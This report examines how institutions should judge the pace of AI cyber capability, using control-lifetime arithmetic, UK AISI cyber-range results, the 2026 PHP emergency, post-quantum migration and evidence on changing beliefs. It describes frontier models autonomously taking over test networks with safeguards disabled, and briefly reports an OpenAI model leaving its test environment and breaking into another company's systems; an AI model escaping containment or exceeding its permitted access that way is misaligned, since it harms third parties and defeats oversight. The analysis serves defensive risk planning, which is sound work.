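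Surveys from 2026 partly support Salvaggio. US security practitioners gave a much earlier date for AGI than the expert panel did, though for a looser definition. Financial regulators, however, were more sceptical than the firms they oversee. Neither the practitioners nor the regulators reported much preparation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials are captivated by AGI.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (October 2025), Salvaggio says he judges systems by their technical capabilities and real uses, not by what people imagine they might someday do. This standard is sensible, but it supports the sceptics less now that Remote Labor Index scores have risen over the past year. A risk owner can apply it without using the word AGI, since a system doesn't have to match people at everything to break into a hospital's network.

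### Attackers don't wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse. A criminal can cause harm with AI without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan are relatively calm about cyberattacks for a separate reason, that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained from these programs because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

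But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to happen by itself. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in such places, so a hospital that cites them as a reason to wait has misread them.

Attackers also have habits, and the NCSC's figures suggest that most successful attacks still use familiar methods. But even if most attackers are slow to adopt new methods, one group that adopts them quickly is enough to do the damage.

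A risk owner can judge whether slow adoption helps by comparing the notice the institution would get with the time it needs to respond. The notice runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm. Waiting is reasonable when the notice is longer than the response time. In a hypothetical example, an insurer faces two risks from AI and needs 18 months to respond to either. AI becomes capable of the relevant task in January 2028, two years earlier than the insurer expected.

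| | A rival automates claims and cuts its prices | An attacker steals records through an old customer website |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| First visible sign | July 2028: the rival announces a successful trial | March 2028: another insurer reports a similar theft |
| Harm can begin | July 2030 | February 2028 |
| Response ready, if work starts at the first sign | January 2030 | September 2029 |
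| Result | Six months early | Nineteen months late |

The rival spends six months on its trial, a year connecting the AI to its claims system and satisfying its supervisor, and another year retraining staff and moving customers over. The insurer sees the trial and has 24 months' notice. Its forecast was two years off, but this did no harm because it was watching its rival rather than relying on the forecast. Evidence about adoption, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, is directly relevant to this risk.

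The attacker needs a capable model and perhaps a month. To replace the website in time, the insurer would have had to start in August 2026, when its only evidence was forecasts and test results. Results from hacking tests would have been more useful for judging this risk than figures for economic growth or programmers' speed, which would have been almost no help.

Some risks fall between the two. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon doesn't need an organisation to adopt AI, but does need materials, equipment and practical skill. In the laboratory trial of virus techniques, novices with AI did no better than those without it. Governments can intervene at the physical steps in making a weapon, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These steps might also give some warning, but only if somebody is checking the orders.

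## What happens to controls when AI progress is underestimated?

Underestimating AI progress does harm only when it affects a decision, by leading an institution to keep a control that attackers can already defeat or to start building the replacement too late. Simple arithmetic shows how large a forecasting error has to be to cause these problems, and the cybersecurity events of 2026 allow a rough check. The costs, losses and numbers of calls in the worked examples are illustrative.

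### How long does a control last?

Suppose a bank's fraud team gets 1,000 suspicious calls a day and has enough staff to check four times as many. If the number of calls doubles every 12 months, it reaches 2,000 after one year and 4,000 after two, so human review remains an adequate control for 24 months.

In general, suppose a control can cope with m times today's threat, and the threat doubles every d months. After t months the threat has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The control reaches its limit when that factor equals m, which takes log2(m) doublings, or d × log2(m) months. For the bank, m is 4, so the control lasts for two doublings.

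Now suppose the bank is wrong about d. Fraudsters have started using AI agents, and calls double every 4 months. The team reaches its limit after 8 months instead of 24. If the bank reviews its controls once a year, it finds out in month 12, when it is getting 8,000 calls a day.

Hiring and training more staff takes the bank another 12 months, so the new team starts work in month 24, when there are 64,000 calls a day. If the bank sized the new team as generously as the old one, for four times the calls on the day of the decision, the team can check 32,000 calls a day, only half the number coming in when it starts. To be ready in month 8, the bank would have had to start hiring four months before the example begins.

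An error in the threat's doubling time, d, usually matters more than an error in m, the multiple of today's load that the control can handle. The control's life is proportional to d, so if the threat doubles three times as fast, the control lasts a third as long. Doubling m adds only one doubling time. If calls double every 4 months, the fraud team would need to handle 64 times today's number to keep up for 24 months.

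Researchers have estimated how quickly the length of hacking task that an AI can complete by itself is doubling. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially beat both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals to find out how long the tasks take people. The study estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

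| Doubling time (d) | Where the figure comes from | Life of a control with m = 4 | m needed to last 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The bank's assumption | 24 months | 4 |
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, since 2019 | 19.6 months | 5.5 |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 16 months | 8 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 11.4 months | 19 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 9.4 months | 34 |
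| 4 months | Illustrative | 8 months | 64 |

The change in AISI's estimate over three months would shorten the control's life by more than half a year. But these are doubling times for task length, and an AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice the threat. Attackers also have to adopt it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. So the threat to a typical company may have been doubling much more slowly than AI's abilities, and the table is better read as a warning about review dates than as a forecast.

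The formula also assumes smooth growth, but AI models arrive one at a time. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular compared two successive OpenAI models on real software and hardware. Success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. A control that depends on a task being too hard for AI may therefore work perfectly until a new model comes out and then fail within days. A security chief who sees no decline between releases can't conclude that the control has years left.

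### When is it worth preparing?

A risk owner who doesn't expect fast progress may still have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose the bank with the voice check plans to replace that check in three years. For $2 million, it could add a stopgap now, such as calling customers back on a number already on file. If cloned voices beat the check before the replacement is ready, the stopgap would prevent $40 million in losses.

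The stopgap costs $2 million whatever happens. Without it, the bank's expected loss is p × $40 million, where p is the probability that the ability arrives before the replacement is ready. The two are equal when p is 2/40, or 5%. The bank should therefore prepare if p is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the avoidable loss.

This threshold is low enough that many sceptics should still buy the stopgap. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that followed. Someone equally doubtful about voice cloning would expect to lose $3.9 million without the stopgap, nearly twice what it costs. The tournament's experts gave 24.6%, which implies an expected loss of $9.8 million, so the stopgap is worth buying on either group's estimate. It would not be worth buying at 2.3%, the probability superforecasters gave to an AI winning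 Olympiad gold by 2025, because the expected loss would be less than the stopgap costs.

Whether the stopgap is worth paying for also depends on how long the replacement will take. Suppose a sceptic sees a 3% chance each year that cloned voices will get past the check. If the replacement is due in one year, p is 3% and the bank can wait. If it is due in three years, p is about 8.7%, and the bank should pay for the stopgap even on the sceptic's estimate.

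The threshold is low partly because the calculation assumes that fraudsters will attack this bank as soon as they can, and that calling customers back will stop all of them. If there is only a 50% chance of an attack, and the stopgap would prevent 80% of the losses, the avoidable loss falls to $16 million and the threshold rises to 12.5%. The sceptic at 9.7% would then be right to wait. The bank may also have better uses for the money. If it faces twenty such risks and can afford to deal with only five, it should start with those where each dollar prevents the largest expected loss, even if some precautions that pass the test have to wait.

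Other changes lower the threshold. If calling customers back also prevents $1 million of ordinary fraud, the net cost is $1 million and the threshold is 2.5%. A bank that couldn't survive a $40 million loss should prepare at a lower probability than the formula gives, because the formula is based only on the average outcome. A bank can also often buy a small part of the preparation first. If finding out which services use the voice check costs $100,000, and doing it early would save $10 million in an emergency, a 1% chance of that emergency is enough to justify it.

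### Mythos and the test networks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had, in a few weeks, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, but it had found them too recently for that figure to show that software makers were slow. Risk owners can't control the lead time before a patch exists, so even a hospital with excellent patching would have been exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws.

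Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting the model. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that around 40 organisations had access, mostly in the US. Such a head start lasts only until another developer catches up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's model became the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't confined to one family of models, according to the same article.

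These simulations take place on "cyber ranges", imitation company networks where AISI tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that security professionals need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the best model in later tests succeeded in six of ten.

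Every model before Mythos had a success rate of zero, so a security chief who followed only that measure would have seen no progress until April. The number of steps completed would have shown that AI was already halfway, since Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos completed 22.

AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest of them, Zero Energy, in tests published on 1 December. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

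| Network | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Best model in later results | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
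| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Zero Energy, a hardened network used to test AI models, took five months to design, build and secure. The two newest models beat it the first time AISI tried them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His staff test AI models for a living and had seen the results from spring. If they misjudged how long the network would last, a company's security team can easily make the same mistake.

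The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The results therefore don't show that someone with a subscription could break into a real company.

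The lack of a security team in the tests may matter most, because real companies rely on noticing intruders as well as keeping them out. At the earlier model's median time of 42.6 hours, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would end on Sunday afternoon. A company that watched its network only in office hours would miss it, but the attacker would have to wait for a weekend. At the later model's median of 15.4 hours, an attack could start at six on any evening and end shortly after nine the next morning. If real attacks took as long as those in the tests, an attacker who had needed a weekend with the earlier model would need only a night with the later one.

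### What attackers were doing meanwhile

Attackers' behaviour has changed more slowly than the test results. On 3 November the NCSC had not yet seen exploitation keep pace with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These statements are compatible because the NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it said they gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

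That is closer to the fraud team's problem than to a break-in at Zero Energy. A control can fail because attacks become more frequent, not only because they become more sophisticated, and a company that copes with ten ordinary intrusions a year may not cope with eighty. Nobody has published a doubling time for these attacks. The NCSC's "marked rise" is consistent with a threat that doubles every four months, but also with one that grows much more slowly.

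### The PHP emergency

The clearest case of a control with an unrecognised time limit came in October. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found several worrying flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. Nobody could work out how to exploit the flaws, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, found a way. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem.

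The judgement that the flaws couldn't be exploited was probably fair in 2024, but leaving them unfixed meant assuming it would stay true. That assumption is the form of dismissal that treats today's abilities as fixed. The control was the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. If attackers' abilities double every 8 months, they grow eightfold in two years, or about 34-fold if the doubling time is 4.7 months. The flaws would be safe in 2026 only if they had been far beyond attackers' abilities in 2024.

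A better forecast might not have been enough to get these flaws fixed. Whittaker describes open-source software as badly underfunded, and the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, says reports of flaws are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. A small team with too many reports will sensibly start with the flaws attackers can use today. The rule for deciding when to prepare also assumes that whoever pays for the precaution would otherwise suffer the loss. Here, a non-profit would have paid for the fix, while millions of websites would have suffered the losses.

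Once the maintainers knew of the danger, they handled it well, spending months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before releasing them publicly on 21 October. Even so, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports an attempted attack on 17 October and widespread activity soon after the release. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins but admits they didn't come. He credits the secrecy, and also the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

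For everyone else, the speed of the response depended on how well they knew their own systems. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Arghire adds that many servers were also running outdated versions. The new releases covered four recent versions of PHP, so an operator with an older one may have had to upgrade the whole system first, which can take weeks. A software inventory would have helped all of these operators, and they could see its value without having a view on AI.

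Website operators had even less time three months earlier. On 17 July, WordPress, which runs on PHP and powers many of the sites affected in October, released an emergency patch. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from a university security centre, reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the warning. A monthly patching cycle assumes that attackers need weeks to turn a published fix into an attack, but in this case even patching every night would have been too slow.

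### Bringing forward the move to new cryptography

Most institutions protect their data and check identities online with cryptography that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. The US standards body NIST has already approved several replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Switching is slow because cryptography is built into everything from websites to cash machines. Many organisations have therefore planned the move over several years, with a date based on when they expect quantum computers to be able to break their current cryptography.

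On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching to those standards "several years out", but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems switched earlier.

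In the statement, the companies also say that the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to*, takes this as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent, but notes that the companies still recommend a faster switch. Outsiders can't judge the danger because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The new schedule is better evidence than the statement's wording, because the companies know what they found and a rushed migration is expensive and takes up their engineers' time.

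A company can hold an accurate belief about AI in general while another part of the company has a plan that contradicts it. Anthropic and OpenAI know more about AI progress than almost anyone, and their executives have publicly predicted very capable systems within a few years. Yet their plans had allowed several more years for cryptography that their models have now weakened. The plans were presumably about quantum computers, and nobody had asked whether AI might weaken the cryptography first.

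The formula for a control's life is little help here, because the mathematical weaknesses had always existed and all that changed between January and November was that somebody found out about them. The rule for when to prepare fits better. Suppose a company plans to finish its switch in four years, and finishing early would cost $2 million and avoid a loss of $40 million, which puts the threshold for p at 5%. If the company sees a 1% chance each year that someone will break its cryptography, p is about 4% and it can keep to the plan. If the announcement raises that chance to 5% a year, p is about 19%, nearly four times the threshold, and finishing early is justified even though a break is still unlikely.

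The calculation is more urgent for information that must stay secret for years. An eavesdropper who stores encrypted medical records today could read them whenever a usable weakness appears, and switching later won't protect copies already taken. If the records must stay secret for ten years, the hospital needs to consider the chance of a break over all ten years, not just until it switches. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed whether their findings matter for stored data, so the hospital has to plan without that information.

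Few institutions could match the two companies' timetable, but suppliers will do part of the work for them. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), released on 2 December, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call to migrate as soon as possible. A bank that rents its computers from Amazon may find much of the change already made. That won't cover its cash machines and thirty-year-old payment software, where the cheapest first step is to list where they use cryptography. Banks that started such a list because of quantum computers will benefit now, even though they were preparing for a different problem.

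### The cost of overreacting

An institution can also lose money by expecting AI to improve faster than it does. Suppose a control costs $2 million to install and can handle a threat up to four times as large as on the day it is installed. An owner who expects the threat to double every 4 months will replace the control in months 8 and 16, spending $4 million more over two years than an owner who expects it to double every 12 months. If the threat does double every 12 months, that $4 million is wasted. If it doubles every 4 months, the second owner saves the $4 million but lacks adequate protection for 16 of the 24 months. If a successful attack would cost $40 million, skipping the replacements saves money on average only if the chance of one during those 16 months is below 10%.

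Software updates can also cause failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, one of a type it releases quickly to keep up with new threats. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike reverted it after 78 minutes, but many machines needed manual repair. AI played no part in that failure, but similar failures become more likely if AI forces institutions to install more updates in a hurry.

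Some precautions interrupt service on purpose. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects warnings from the PHP emergency that websites might go offline until their operators installed the fix. A shop that closes its website for an afternoon loses sales, and a hospital that closes its appointment system delays treatment.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response to the PHP flaws was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't show which it was, because there would have been few whether the fixes and closures worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Comparing servers that operators patched at once with similar ones they left unpatched for a week would give better evidence. If attackers broke into hardly any of the second group, the rush achieved little.

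A security chief has to decide how long to test a patch before installing it. Suppose that installing a patch immediately carries a 2% chance of an outage costing $10 million, and that three days of testing would cut the chance to 0.5%. Testing would then save an average of $150,000 in outage costs. If a successful attack would cost $40 million, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack during those three days is below about 0.4%. For a public website with a flaw like the one in WordPress, the chance is almost certainly higher, so the security chief should install the patch at once. For an X-ray machine with no connection to the internet, the chance is probably lower, and an untested patch may be the greater danger.

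Neither a blanket order to patch everything immediately nor a fixed two-week cycle accounts for this difference. Institutions can also make fast patching less risky by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it. This takes staff and spare equipment, which are easier to arrange before an emergency than during one.

### Bad forecasts or bad basics?

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that weak controls stem from older problems rather than from a failure to take AI seriously. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US government's audit office (GAO), describes a widespread attack in February in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to compromise devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Martin reports that over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests,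 mostly through basic means such as exposed login details.

Security experts were warning that human attackers could exploit weak passwords long before AI could write text, so underestimating AI can't be the main reason a company still has them in 2026. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives a simpler explanation, warning that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. CMS likewise advises companies to review systems that their makers no longer support, and cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which 48% of data breaches involved a third party. Even a company that forecasts AI progress well and keeps its own computers up to date can lose data through a less prepared supplier.

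Beliefs about AI may affect how long people tolerate weak basic security. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief executive said in November that AI hadn't invented new ways to attack, but had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a vast scale. Tolerating a flaw can be reasonable while it is expensive to exploit. Suppose a small clinic has $500 worth of data to steal, and breaking in would take $1,000 of a skilled criminal's time. Nobody would bother, so the clinic is safe despite its poor security. If an AI agent can do the job for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the clinic becomes a profitable target even though nothing about it has changed. Its managers may have blamed the budget for their old computers, but that budget was adequate only if attacks stayed expensive.

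The surveys of risk owners report beliefs and actions separately, so they can't show whether one affects the other. The PHP emergency would make a better test. Researchers could ask several hundred organisations what they had expected AI to be able to do by the end of 2026, preferably using forecasts written down before October, and then measure how many hours each took to install the fix. They would have to compare organisations with similar budgets, staff numbers and equipment age. If those that had expected faster progress still installed the fix sooner, that would suggest beliefs affect how organisations act.

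Even if companies with better forecasts of AI progress also patch faster, the forecasts may not be the cause. A company with good security staff is likely to do both well, because the same people do both jobs. Changes within one organisation would be more informative. If a hospital's board raised its expectations of AI in June, and the hospital was patching faster by October with the same staff and money, the board's beliefs would be a more plausible cause. If patching improved only at hospitals that also received new money, the budget would be the better explanation.

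On the evidence so far, basic security failings probably explain most successful attacks, while mistaken expectations about progress matter more for work that takes years. The flaws in PHP went unfixed partly because people thought nobody could exploit them, and two AI companies had scheduled their cryptography work on the assumption that progress would be slower. Defenders who see the danger also face delays. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses very little if their AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital has to be sure that its own agent won't switch off the wrong machine.

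## What changes risk owners' beliefs about AI capability?

Arguments have changed few people's minds about AI, even when researchers paid people to persuade one another. Events have changed more minds, at least judging by official documents. In May 2026, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, three British authorities said that AI had become better than skilled people at cyber work. No published study appears to have measured what boards or regulators expected of AI before and after an argument, a demonstration or an exercise. The evidence comes instead from forecasters, the public and the behaviour of institutions. Much of it is about AI's dangers rather than its abilities.

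### Paying people to persuade each other

The 2022 forecasting tournament, in which both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, also tested whether participants could persuade each other. They discussed their forecasts for four months, and the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive written arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

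The groups did not move closer together, which they should have done if participants had treated one another's views as evidence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation, because their forecasts were extreme only for distant dates. A board chair who wants directors to take each other's evidence seriously would probably do better to ask about next year than about 2100.

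Several participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question. Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread, though they often had in conversation. A third suspected that dividing people into teams made them stubborn. The tournament may therefore have been a poor test of how well argument can change minds in a boardroom.

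### Eighty hours with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a richer format that included video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work by eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

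The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments: AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

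The sceptics and the worried experts hardly disagreed about AI capability in the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median worried expert gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, with the worried experts expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether argument can change a risk owner's view of what AI will be able to do in three years.

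Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

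An example from the institute shows why even a good crux closes so little of the gap. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that the crux event will happen. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but only to 3.37%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 1%, as it must be for anyone who reasons consistently.

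The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. In July 2026 an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company's systems. That sounds like such a demonstration, but no published follow-up shows whether it persuaded them. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. If directors are similar, a warning from the chair of another bank may persuade them more than one from a researcher.

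### Talks and short texts

People who know little about the subject seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

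Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose between seven bands and the median can jump a whole band when only a few people move to the next one. The mean rose by six points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

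Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average rise was 12 points, compared with three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Most directors are probably closer to the first group, which is encouraging for anyone who briefs boards.

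But these people had chosen to attend, and 93% of them already agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority. They gave their second answers straight after the event, and there was no comparison group. The newcomers moved towards the speaker's view, but a persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way. To learn whether such an event improves judgement, researchers would have to ask attendees to predict something that can soon be checked, such as the best benchmark score in six months' time.

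Field gave AI experts short texts to read in an experiment with a comparison group. Their views hardly changed, even among those who read the text rated most convincing, an extract by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell. One participant complained that a text extrapolated "naively" from a set of data points. But simple trends have forecast AI at least as well as most people have, so some experts are rejecting a kind of argument with one of the better forecasting records.

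### Nine months of news

The expert panel forecast twice how much AI will matter by 2040, which gives a rare record of the same people answering the same question again. The panel's ten-level scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
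| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, even though nobody was trying to persuade the panel. At first, the largest group of superforecasters thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely outcome. Nine months later, the largest group chose "technology of the century". Meanwhile, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

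The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. These are small changes for nine months in which AI won olympiad gold and Mythos appeared. Some of this is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, but some participants may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same news. The scale also measures AI's importance to society, so a participant could have become much more impressed by AI's abilities without changing their forecast.

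If directors react to AI news as the public does, news alone will be slow to correct their beliefs. Risk owners responsible for computer security may react more like the superforecasters, but nobody has tested this.

### From Mythos to a stress test

Financial authorities reacted to Mythos within days. On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview.

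The first British response was calmer. On 22 April a group of financial firms and authorities convened by the Bank of England announced that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). CMS reports that the Bank's governor got Anthropic to agree to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20, on the weaknesses Mythos had found.

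On 15 May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the cyber abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. For official documents, this was a quick change from a year earlier, when the NCSC expected skilled people to remain necessary for advanced attacks until 2027 and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee proposed to monitor AI.

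More than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, but Anthropic's Mythos model changed what authorities were willing to write even though it hurt no one. Few organisations could use the model, so most officials had to rely on Anthropic's account of it. The AI Security Institute's tests probably made that account easier to believe.

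It is harder to know how much anyone's private beliefs changed. Before Mythos appeared, 57% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey named AI-driven cyber threats as a top risk. For them, Mythos may have made a known danger urgent. The April announcement and the May statement don't necessarily conflict, since a bank can be prepared for a very capable attacker.

### What the statement changed for firms

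The authorities listed steps for firms in five areas, including fixing software flaws faster, controlling suppliers and recovering from attacks. In a footnote, they said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless advises clients not to dismiss the statement. Regulated firms already had to have effective controls, but Baker McKenzie expects supervisors to judge those controls against a greater threat. The rules are technology-neutral, so what they require is meant to change as threats do. A bank that repaired serious flaws within two weeks might have satisfied its supervisor in 2025 but not now, under the same rule.

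But the authorities set no deadline for fixing flaws or replacing obsolete systems, so a bank that changes nothing can argue that it already complies. Baker McKenzie also found it unclear whether every firm should consider AI-based defences or only those that use frontier AI. It suggests that each firm record why it did or didn't adopt these defences, which would at least make some implied beliefs explicit.

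Warnings continued through the summer. *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England both published reports in July on the risks of AI models to financial institutions. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor told the G20 in August that these risks would cross national borders. The Financial Stability Board's warning to G20 leaders was also about cyberattacks, according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026).

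A more demanding measure came in November. The Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and the resulting disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests in January, before Mythos, so the model was not the only reason for the test. Even with the committee's request and Mythos's striking demonstration, the test will come at least a year after the committee asked for it.

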